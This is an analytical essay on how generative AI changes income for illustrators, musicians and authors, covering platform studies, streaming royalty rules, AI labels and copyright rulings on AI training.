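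Comparing franchises also helps rule out the possibility that artists post less because they object to AI companies using their pictures. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study of the photo site Unsplash, which released 25,000 images in 2020 for training commercial AI. According to Kim and colleagues, photographers whose pictures were in such training data uploaded less. Artists' fear that their work would be used for training could also have lowered uploads on Pixiv, but it would not explain why viewers bookmarked fewer pictures in the franchises where AI was most common.

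Illustrators adapted a little. Viewers search for pictures by tag, such as "black hair". Among the 15% of illustrators who had relied most on tags that AI users also favoured, the share of posts with those tags fell by about two percentage points after the launch, from about 20%. Illustrators who drew the franchises with the most AI pictures began to draw a slightly wider range of franchises. Both responses are ways to avoid competition, but drawing more franchises may also make it harder to build a following in any one of them.

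Pixiv can gain while illustrators lose. It sells advertising and premium subscriptions and takes 10% of what artists earn from paid requests and subscriptions on the site, so AI pictures help it if they bring in more users. Kim and colleagues had no data on artists' earnings, and many artists also sell on other sites. The study's data end in March 2023, shortly before Pixiv restricted mass uploads.

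### Commissions after the NovelAI leak

Three days after NovelAI launched its image generator, hackers stole the model and published it, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it for free. It spread quickly in China, where few people had been able to use foreign image generators. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines how the leak affected Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission artists and the site takes 5%. It compares orders for full-body drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with orders for wallpaper images, which the model was unlikely to do well.

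Zhang and colleagues report that the average price of a character drawing fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These figures are inconsistent, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the old price would bring in 20% less revenue. As in the stock-image study, the percentages are changes in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, the price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

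Much of the drop in price occurred because most of the new customers wanted cheap pictures for personal use. Orders for commercial use became only about 9% cheaper, and revenue from them rose by about a third, so an artist who took only commercial orders was probably better off. An artist who did three times as many personal drawings at half the price earned more per hour only if AI cut the time per drawing by more than half.

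Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97% of the orders after it and received 98% of the revenue. Newcomers with AI did not take over this market the way they had taken over AI posting on Pixiv. Zhang and colleagues think this is because customers ask for repeated changes to a commission, which the model could not make on its own. Their data do not show which established artists used AI. The data also end in February 2023, so newcomers had less than five months to build a reputation.

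The estimates compare one affected category with only one other, so a popular new game that increased demand for character drawings that autumn could have produced the same increase in orders. The prices are the minimum budgets that customers posted, and artists completed only about a third of the orders, although revenue from completed orders also grew. The study does not show how income was divided among the established artists, so a few of them could have received most of the group's 97% share.

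The same AI software took viewers away from illustrators on Pixiv but came with more paid work on Mihuashi. People browsing free pictures on Pixiv can easily look at an AI picture instead of a drawing. Customers on Mihuashi want specific pictures, such as a portrait of a character they invented, which a person or a tool has to make, and more people ordered them when they became cheaper.

### Paying for proof that a person drew it

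Later evidence on prices is thinner and comes mostly from interviews. One Bangladeshi designer quoted in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) said that freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now charge $1 to $3. The designer first blamed inexperienced newcomers who undercut one another, then template sites and AI.

Many customers in the Chinese communities that commission anime art still want work drawn by hand. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in these communities and found that customers value the artist's effort and talking with the artist as well as the picture. Artists with larger followings can generally charge more, which fits Adler's account of stardom.

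Customers pay extra for hand-drawn work, so an artist can profit by using AI secretly. Honest artists have trouble proving that they drew their work by hand. Shen and colleagues cite an online experiment in which 12,500 people correctly distinguished AI images from human ones only about 62% of the time. Some communities have responded with a drawing bet called an AI *duidu*. A customer or other member challenges an artist suspected of using AI, and both sides often leave money with an intermediary, sometimes two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, and members vote on whether the disputed work was made by hand.

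The artist won none of the cases that the 17 participants described, but many bets were called off, and the sample included far more challengers and intermediaries than accused artists. One accused artist reported online bullying to the police. A livestream also cannot prove how someone drew an earlier picture. Suspicion harms artists, though probably least those with many followers who have watched them draw for years. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human work, reliable proof of origin becomes economically important. If a company or platform controls that proof, artists may depend on it much as authors depend on Amazon's rankings.

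### What data from 2022 and 2023 can say about 2026

The Pixiv study compares illustrators with comic artists, who were protected in 2022 because image generators struggled to keep a character's face and clothes the same from one picture to the next. Newer models can largely do this when given a picture of the character as a reference, so comic artists no longer have that protection. Repeating the comparison today could understate AI's effect. If both groups had lost a third of their audience to AI, the comparison would show no difference between them. The 10.1% fall is best read as the effect of one early tool over six months on artists who worked in single pictures.

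Commercial commissions on Mihuashi may also be less protected than they were. Zhang and colleagues attributed that protection partly to the leaked model's lack of fine detail and its inability to make small corrections. Current models can change part of a picture when a user describes the change, so a company that needs a character drawing has less reason to hire an artist. The study's finding that the increase in orders outweighed the fall in prices comes from a period when most people still needed an artist to get a usable picture.

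Some of the artists' other advantages remain even when AI draws well. A photographer can supply a signed release from a real person, and a customer who wants a hand-drawn portrait will not be satisfied with a generated one. These advantages do little for a stock illustrator whose buyers care only about the finished image. That illustrator now competes with many more sellers, and the site sets both the price and the 33% share.

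## How platforms decide what is seen and paid

A stock-image site decides how much an artist earns per picture. A music streaming service decides which songs to suggest to subscribers and how to divide the money they pay. Both decisions matter more as the number of songs grows. The French service Deezer received about 180,000 new tracks a day in June 2026. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take more than a year to play.

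Suppose a service suggests 30 new songs a week to each subscriber. If uploads double and that number stays the same, the average new song's chance of being suggested halves. Established singers can still reach fans who search for them by name. Newcomers have few such fans, so they depend more on how the service ranks songs, whether it labels them and when it pays for them.

### AI tracks on Deezer

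Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025, when they made up about 10% of uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The table gives later figures from Deezer (2025), Mixmag's *Almost half of all music uploaded to Deezer daily is AI-generated* and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

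| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | about 90,000 |

AI tracks made up more than half of uploads to Deezer only on June's peak days, although the company announced in July that they had passed half. Uploads of other tracks, which may include some that musicians made partly with AI, have hardly changed, so AI has so far added to the supply without replacing them. Established authors on Amazon likewise kept writing books without AI.

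By August 2026 Deezer had found 42 million AI tracks, 13.4 million of them from 2025. At 90,000 a day, eight months of new uploads would account for only 22 million of the remaining 29 million, so Deezer may also have found AI tracks among older uploads.

AI-generated tracks attract only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks and use automated accounts to play them, earning royalties without any listeners. AI makes this easier because they can spread the plays over thousands of tracks, so that no single track's total looks suspicious.

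If AI tracks get 2% of streams on Deezer and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI music is only 0.3% of all streams. The fake streams are the other 1.7%, or about a fifth of all fraud on Deezer, so most fraud there uses other music. Listening is also low on Apple Music, where more than a third of monthly uploads were fully AI-generated in April 2026 but AI music had less than 0.5% of listening, according to Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*.

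Deezer keeps every AI track it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why such tracks get a low share of listening. The low share therefore doesn't show that people reject AI songs. The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band in 2025, gained millions of Spotify streams within weeks. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) notes that its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers.

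Music less than a year old made up 14% of UK streams in 2021. If AI tracks were half of new music and as popular as the rest of it, they would get roughly 7% of streams. That share could grow as AI tracks accumulated in the older catalogue.

### Dividing the royalty pool

Streaming services pay rights holders a fixed share of revenue, about two thirds, and divide it according to each recording's share of all streams. This is a pro-rata royalty pool. If the pool is P and an artist has s of the service's S streams, the artist's recordings receive

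P × s/S

If the pool is 1,000,000 units and AI tracks get 2% of streams, 20,000 units go to AI tracks and 980,000 to everyone else. This split is the same whether AI tracks are a tenth or nine tenths of uploads, because a track that nobody plays earns nothing. An artist whose recordings would have earned 100 units without AI earns 98, assuming listeners play other music in the same proportions as before.

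AI-generated music can reduce other artists' income even when their play counts don't fall. A subscriber who plays AI-generated sleep music all night may listen to as many songs during the day as before, but the extra streams reduce everyone else's share of the royalty pool.

The table compares other ways to divide the same pool. It assumes that 100,000 subscribers each contribute 10 units and play an average of 1,000 tracks a month, so each stream is worth 0.01 units. AI tracks have 2% of streams in every case.

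| Rule and source of the AI streams | AI tracks receive | Other artists receive |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata, all streams count | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Pro-rata, service removes the 85% that are fake | about 3,050 | about 996,950 |
| Pro-rata, service excludes all AI streams | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Each fee divided separately, everyone plays 2% AI | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Each fee divided separately, 1,000 heavy listeners play only AI | 10,000 | 990,000 |
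| Each fee divided separately, 40 automated accounts play only AI | 400 | 999,600 |

Dividing each listener's fee separately works best against fraud. An automated account that plays 30 seconds of each track can produce 50,000 streams in about 17 days. In a pro-rata pool, those streams earn 500 units in royalties from a 10-unit fee. If the service divides each fee separately, they can earn at most 10 units.

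User-centric payment does less to limit what goes to AI music that people choose to hear. If 4,000 light listeners play only AI tracks, at 500 streams each, they also produce 2% of streams. AI tracks would receive all of their fees, 40,000 units, which is twice what they would earn under pro-rata.

Excluding AI streams returns the 20,000 units to human musicians, but most of them go to artists who are already popular, because the service divides the units by streams. At their 2020 shares of UK streams, the top 1% of artists would get almost 16,000 units and the bottom 90% would get about 400.

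Services can also pay AI tracks at a lower rate. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in November 2025 that this would require a "massive change" in payment policies, according to The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025). Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) still described ending payment for AI tracks as a possible future step.

Payout rules can affect small artists more than AI does. In 2024 Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. A musician with 50 songs at 900 streams each earns nothing from the recordings, while one with the same 45,000 streams on a single song is paid for all of them. The rule discourages people from uploading thousands of tracks that each get a few plays, but it treats musicians with small followings the same way.

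### What each service allows

*Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) describes Spotify's approach as opposing fraud, not AI. Other services have gone further. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that Bandcamp has banned AI-generated tracks and that Tidal had already stopped paying for them. Tidal announced a ban on fully AI-generated music in November 2026, according to *AI-Generated Music* (Grace L., 2026).

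| Service | How it identifies AI work | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Its own detector | Labels fully AI-generated music and keeps it out of recommendations; pays for genuine streams; deletes AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Voluntary credits for songs; disclosure and staff review for artist profiles | Keeps AI "personas", spam and low-effort tracks out of recommendations; pays for genuine streams |
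| Apple Music | Compulsory tags from labels and distributors | Plans a visible "Made With AI" label by the end of 2026 |
| YouTube | Uploaders disclose realistic AI-made scenes | Labels those videos; denies advertising income to mass-produced or repetitive ones |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | Authors declare AI-generated text, images and translations | Shows readers nothing; limits how many books anyone can publish |

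Since September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a person who does not exist. By default, it leaves those profiles out of its recommendations, though subscribers who follow one may still see its music. Spotify states that the badge does not depend on how the artist made the music. A singer who performs every note could therefore receive it for using a lifelike AI portrait, and someone who generates every song with AI could avoid it by using their own name and face.

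Spotify has also removed 75 million tracks that it considered AI-generated slop or spam and filtered another 50 million out of recommendations (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). Houghton adds that Spotify uses skip rates and listeners' complaints to decide which tracks to filter. Listeners skip worthless tracks, but they also skip unfamiliar or difficult music, so this test may sometimes hide human work that has yet to find its audience.

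Apple relies on its music suppliers to disclose the use of AI. When it introduced voluntary tags in March 2026, Anthony (2026), in *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, objected that Apple treated a missing tag as a statement that no AI was used. Dishonest suppliers could therefore gain by staying silent. In August, Apple made the tags compulsory for any song in which AI created "a material portion". It also told suppliers that it has a tool to check their tags, according to Belfiore (2026), in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés*.

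Record companies and performers' organizations have proposed a common standard with two labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". A song qualifies as assisted only if people made most of it and performed the lead vocals and main instruments. The musician from LANDR's survey who sings badly and uses a generated voice would probably get the "AI-Generated" label, even after writing the song and playing everything else, while established singers who use AI to mix their recordings would not.

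YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI scenes since 2024, and in 2025 it clarified that its advertising programme excludes mass-produced videos, whether or not AI made them. Amazon has asked authors about their use of AI since 2023 but does not publish the answers. Amazon's readers therefore have less information about AI use in a novel than Deezer's subscribers have about AI use in a song, although AI works make up a much larger share of genre fiction sales than of listening on Deezer.

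### Recommendations and unequal incomes

Recommendation systems may concentrate income even among human creators. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026; first posted September 2025) examines earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most subscribers come from elsewhere. The researchers bought Patreon's data for March 2018, 2021 and 2024 and compared creators who each used only one outside platform, along with some who used none.

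They fitted a power law to earnings above a minimum level. Under a power law with exponent α, the share of creators who earn at least x is proportional to x^−(α−1). If α is 2, then out of 10,000 creators who earn at least $100 a month, 1,000 earn at least $1,000. If α is 1.8, about 1,600 do, and if α is 2.24, about 575 do. A lower exponent means that a larger share of the money goes to the top earners.

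| Outside platform, 2024 | Exponent α | Median monthly earnings on Patreon |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | $43 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | $53 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | $42 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | $44 |
| None, only Patreon | 2.24 | $55 |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | $72 |

Earnings are most unequal on YouTube and Instagram, whose recommendation systems Strauss and colleagues consider stronger. Instagram's exponent fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, while the platform was moving from posts by accounts people followed to recommended posts.

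To explain the pattern, Strauss and colleagues use a model in which a new viewer goes to a random creator with probability γ and otherwise goes to creators in proportion to their existing popularity. This gives

α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.2, α is 2.25. If γ is 0, so that popularity decides everything, α is 2. No value of γ between 0 and 1 produces an exponent below 2, so the model cannot explain the figures for YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook. Something else must make earnings on these platforms more unequal than the model predicts.

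One possible explanation is the rate at which viewers become paying fans. Earnings on Patreon are the product of a creator's audience, the share of it that pays, and the average payment. Suppose the audience follows a power law with an exponent of 2, and payments per viewer are proportional to audience size to the power 0.25. A creator with ten times the audience then earns about 1.8 times as much from each viewer. The exponent for earnings becomes 1 + 1/1.25, or 1.8, which matches the figure for YouTube without any difference in how YouTube recommends videos.

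Creators also choose their platforms. Adult material made up 58% of the Twitter/X group in 2024 and 12% of the YouTube group, and its customers may be more willing to pay. Successful YouTubers earn money from advertising and may not need Patreon. The data track groups rather than individual creators, so Instagram's change could come from different people joining. About a third of creators hid their earnings, so Strauss and colleagues predicted the missing figures from the number of paying members and other details. The predictions were off by an average of $81 a month, more than the typical creator earned, although errors of that size matter less for the highest earners.

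Strauss and colleagues accept that they have not shown that recommendations cause the inequality. A better test would follow the same creators before and after a platform changed its recommendations, or when they moved to another platform. They expect a surge of AI content to make people rely more on the platforms that filter it, and they doubt that easier entry will reduce inequality unless the ranking systems change.

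### Paying creators when AI is available

A platform might be able to encourage human work even if it cannot tell who used AI. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models creators who can either make the kind of work they prefer, at a cost, or get a work of a random kind from an AI model for free. The AI model produces too much of some kinds and too little of others, which lowers audience engagement and therefore the platform's income.

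Suppose half of a service's listeners want pop and half want folk, and an AI model produces 80% pop and 20% folk. In one version of the model, engagement with each genre is the square root of its share of listeners multiplied by its share of songs. If everyone uses AI, total engagement is

√(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.95

compared with 1 if the songs matched listeners' tastes. Each folk song earns twice as much as each pop song because there are fewer of them, but that may not cover the cost of recording one by hand. A bonus for folk songs can close the gap. Folk musicians would get it for every song, while AI users would get it for only a fifth of theirs, so the platform can favour human work without detecting AI.

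The platform has only a modest reason to pay. In this example, perfect matching would raise its income by 5.4%, so it would lose money on any scheme that cost more than that. The scheme also works only if AI users can't control what they get. Current music generators let users ask for folk songs, so a user could collect the bonus every time.

Chaimanowong's review covers other models with different conclusions. Luo, Manzoor and Yang found that creators are better off when the platform pays them, but that the platform's profit is highest when it pays them nothing. Yuan and colleagues argued that platforms should charge for AI use, because otherwise weak creators who adopt it will drive strong ones away. Chen, Ke and Shin showed that the most accurate detector is not always the best for the platform.

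Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, model a platform that buys human work and also generates its own with AI. The AI needs human work to learn from, but each additional piece improves it less. They prove that if work in each field helps AI produce work in the others, the platform keeps buying some human work in every field. It may buy more than its audience wants in fields that are especially useful for training. When they add data brokers between the platform and creators to the model, the platform's revenue and total welfare both fall.

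Creators' income can fall steeply even if demand for human work continues. Suppose a platform needs 100 units of work in a single field and can use AI to generate 4√x units from x units of human work. It then buys only 67 units from creators and generates the other 33. If a creator's cost rises with the square of output, as the model allows, the payment falls to 0.67² of its old level, or about 45%.

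A streaming service that owned AI tracks would have a more direct conflict of interest. For every 1,000,000 units paid into the royalty pool, the service keeps about 500,000. If it generated its own background music and steered 10% of streams to it, it would also collect 100,000 units from the pool. Its income would rise by a fifth with no new subscribers, and other rights holders would lose a tenth of theirs. A service that only hosts other people's AI tracks gains from them only if they attract or keep subscribers, since its share of revenue is the same whoever receives the rest.

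Spotify also plans to sell AI tools. It hopes to launch a service in early 2027 that lets subscribers make covers and remixes of existing songs for an extra $4 to $5 a month, according to a Korean account of a Financial Times story (송, 2026, *스포티파이 AI 리믹스, 유니버설 계약은 끝났지만 주요 스타 설득이 원로보다 어렵다*). Spotify has an agreement with Universal, but it still has to settle how to share the revenue and persuade major artists to take part. Other musicians will lose income if the remixes draw on the ordinary royalty pool, but not if Spotify pays for them entirely from the new fee and the remixes don't replace ordinary listening.

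Refusing to pay for AI work can also benefit a platform. Since 2020, YouTube's terms have allowed it to run advertisements on videos without giving the uploaders a share, so it keeps all the revenue if it denies payment to a channel but continues to advertise on it. When Deezer removes fake streams from a royalty pool, however, the money goes to the remaining rights holders.

### Labels for human work

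Deezer (2026) reported in November that 80% of respondents to an Ipsos survey it had commissioned wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated songs, but only 41% wanted to filter them out. Over half of all respondents thought it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing and mixing.

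Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it benefits when people are worried, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that, in surveys by the data company Luminate, net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, although about a third of people were indifferent.

Many listeners cannot act on their preference without help. Three quarters of the streaming users surveyed believed their playlists had no fully AI-generated music, but 57% of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. These are different groups, and one track in a large collection is easy to overlook. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant getting all three right, someone guessing would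 pass one time in eight, so people did worse than chance and probably mistook AI songs for human ones.

AI labels would currently protect little streaming income. If genuine listening to AI music is 0.3% of streams, persuading all those listeners to switch would move about 3,000 units of a 1,000,000-unit pool to other artists. Labels could matter more if services began to recommend AI music freely and its share approached 7%. They could also matter more for books, where AI's share of sales is larger, and for hand-drawn commissions.

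A label also gives power to whoever awards it. To receive a "Verified by Spotify" badge, artists need steady listening over time and signs of a real career, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social accounts, according to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*. By August 2026, Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of artists, most of them independent, including more than 99% of those its listeners actively search for. A teenager who has just uploaded a first song would not qualify. If listeners come to treat a missing badge as a sign of AI, the label will protect established musicians at the expense of human newcomers.

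Deezer's detector creates a smaller risk of this kind because it examines the sound and ignores the artist's career. Deezer estimates that it wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. With about 90,000 human tracks a day, that could still mean up to nine mistakes a day, or more than 3,000 a year, although Deezer labels whole albums to reduce errors. A musician who is wrongly flagged loses every recommendation on Deezer. The music magazine Billboard also uses the detector to identify AI songs in its charts, so an error could affect the musician there too.

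AI labels may also become less informative as AI use spreads. Two thirds of the musicians in the Moises survey used AI, mostly for technical tasks. If a label covered all AI-assisted music, as most of Deezer's respondents want, it would appear on a large share of professional recordings, and listeners would learn little from it about who wrote or performed them. A label for fully generated songs is more useful, but people who make such songs can avoid it by adding a little human work.

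How much control a platform gains depends on how it uses AI labels. Deezer has promised a filter by the end of 2026 that will let each subscriber choose to remove AI music from search results. A platform that excludes AI tracks from recommendations makes that choice for everyone, and it could later extend the same rule to music it finds expensive or inconvenient. On present evidence, exclusion probably protects musicians' income more than labels do, because it limits AI's share of listening even among people who don't care how a song was made.

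Strauss and colleagues suggest reducing that control by requiring platforms to let creators take their followers with them when they leave. A musician whom Spotify wrongly labels an AI persona can appeal, but Spotify decides the appeal, and the musician's followers stay on Spotify.

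## Copyright catalogues and the sharing of licence money

Spotify controls which songs its subscribers hear, but it cannot sell them remixes without permission from the companies that own the songs. Owners of music and books want similar control over AI developers, who copy huge numbers of works to train their models. If the law requires a licence for that copying, a few large owners can decide which developers get their material and at what price. If it doesn't, developers owe creators nothing for the copying, even when their models compete with the creators' work.

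A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the words and music. Labels often own the first, and music publishers usually control the second for songwriters. Novelists normally keep their copyright and license it to a publisher. Self-published authors and independent musicians often own all their copyrights but have to enforce them on their own.

The US doctrine of fair use permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* explains that no word count or percentage decides whether copying is fair use. AI developers argue that training is fair use because a model learns from works to make new ones and does not republish them.

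### Three rulings on training

In June 2025, two judges in the same California court ruled for AI developers within days of each other, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Under this ruling, a developer can train on a book after buying one copy, so its author can't bargain for more than the price of that copy. A developer could buy 500,000 books at $15 each for $7.5 million, and if the books were second-hand, their authors would receive nothing.

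In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of market dilution, the argument he thought strongest. Under this argument, a model trained on books can help people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if none of the new books copies them. Alsup had rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Authors who sue now can cite the fall in genre-fiction revenue per book that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured a year after the ruling.

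The third ruling, from a higher court, went against the developer. In Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, three judges of the Third Circuit appeals court held that Ross, a start-up, had infringed copyright by training a legal search engine on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Ross already had about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. It needed examples of which passages answer which questions, so a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, many with questions based on Westlaw's summaries. Ross then ran advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw.

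The judges also counted harm to the market for training licences. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes their finding that this market "is rapidly developing". Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count lost training fees as harm. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner can always say that a copier should have paid for a licence. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, every licence a label or publisher sells will become evidence against developers that train without one.

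The ruling is narrower than Mills's headline suggests. Ross's tool found existing passages and wrote nothing new, and it competed directly with the service whose text it had used. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. The ruling binds only the federal trial courts in the Third Circuit (Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands), while the main suits over books and music are in California, New York and Massachusetts.

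Rights holders' groups welcomed the ruling, including the Copyright Alliance, whose view Madigan (2026) gives in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a text when there are only a few ways to express its idea. So writers' organizations do not all want stronger copyright. In November, Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

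### The labels' deals with Udio and Suno

Universal, Sony and Warner had 75% of UK streams in 2021, so a developer that wants to license popular music for training has to deal with them. In 2024 the three companies sued Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Suno has acknowledged in court that its training data included nearly every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet.

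Two of the three majors then settled. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the companies agreed to build a licensed AI music service. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later, and Suno bought Songkick, Warner's concert listings service, as part of the deal.

The settlements limited what users could do with the songs they made. Udio stopped letting people download their songs, apart from a short window after users complained, so anyone who had planned to sell them on Spotify no longer could. Suno promised Warner that it would replace its models with licensed ones, stop free users from downloading songs and limit downloads for subscribers. It released its licensed model in September 2026. The owners of old recordings gained some control over newcomers who had never copied those recordings.

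Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. Their first case covers 560 recordings, and a second, filed in 2026, covers more than 60,000. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno asked the judge on 30 October to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide the first case, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

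The second suit raises the potential damages. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful copying. Damages could run from $420,000 to $84 million for 560 recordings, and from $45 million to $9 billion for 60,000. The $9 billion maximum exceeds Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. Courts rarely award the maximum, and they may count an album as one work, but even a small chance of such a loss gives a company a strong reason to settle.

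The labels also claim that Suno got around YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the addresses of its media files to prevent downloading. Breaking a protection system can be illegal in itself, and fair use may not be a defence. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made a similar claim against Anthropic in October 2026. So even if training is fair use, owners may be able to sue over how a developer obtained the works.

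Sony has not settled with Udio either. In July it filed a second New York suit against an AI music generator, covering thousands of recordings, after a judge refused to let it expand the first one (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

Music owners have also sued developers of language models, so far with less success. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* describes a suit by Sony Music and Warner Chappell over lyrics and sheet music. The companies object, among other things, to Anthropic's destructive scanning of printed copies, the method that Alsup approved for books. In November a California judge dismissed other music publishers' claims over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

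### GEMA's win in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won its case against Suno in Munich at the end of July 2026. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA showed that prompts could make Suno reproduce songs such as Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". The court rejected Suno's defence that its model had only learned patterns. It ordered Suno to disclose what it had earned from the infringement, after which Suno will have to pay damages. Suno said it was considering an appeal.

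European Union law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (analysing large collections by computer) unless the owner has opted out. The Munich court held that this exception covers temporary copies made for analysis but not a model that memorizes songs. Suno had trained its models in the United States, but the court applied European law because people in Germany could use the tool. A developer that wants European customers therefore can't avoid European copyright law by training elsewhere.

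Green calls the judgment a clear finding that training without a licence is illegal, but the evidence GEMA relied on was narrower. Models mostly memorize works that appear many times in their training data, which in music means hits. GEMA could show that Suno reproduced "Forever Young", but an obscure songwriter may find that no prompt reproduces their songs. In Britain, the High Court found in November 2025 that Stability AI's image model did not contain copies of the photographs it was trained on. The photo agency Getty Images had already dropped its claim about the training itself.

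### How much a catalogue owner can ask

The major labels' bargaining power depends on whether a developer needs all three of their catalogues or only one. One way to estimate that power is the Shapley value. It gives each party the average of what it adds to a venture across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose a music generator earns 100 units if it has enough licensed music and nothing otherwise, and the three majors are equally large.

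| Catalogues the generator needs | Developer receives | Each major receives |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 25 | 25 |
| Any two | 50 | 16.7 |
| Any one | 75 | 8.3 |
| None, because training is fair use | 100 | 0 |

Suno's licensed model is a test of this because Suno has no agreement with Universal or Sony. If the model sells as well as Suno's earlier ones, the market is probably closer to the third row, and competition among the labels would hold down the price of a licence. Universal and Sony would then gain more from Suno's past copying than from any future deal.

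A single independent musician receives almost nothing in any row, because a model trained on millions of songs works just as well without that musician's songs. If independent labels that together own a quarter of popular music negotiated as one, they would count as a fourth major. If all four catalogues were necessary, the independents and each of the other parties would receive 20 units.

### Would compulsory licences protect creators or big companies?

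Ross, a small developer, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* adds that Ross then paid a third party for material, and that Thomson Reuters pointed to this payment as evidence of a licensing market. Thomson Reuters meanwhile trained its own search tool on the summaries. Ross shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the case, more than five years before the appeal court ruled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), whereas Suno has attracted enough investment to keep fighting in court.

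Thomson Reuters replied that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had. A start-up that trains on its own examples pays more but does not depend on a competitor. That option is less useful in music, where a generator needs many kinds of recordings, although a developer could commission some of them.

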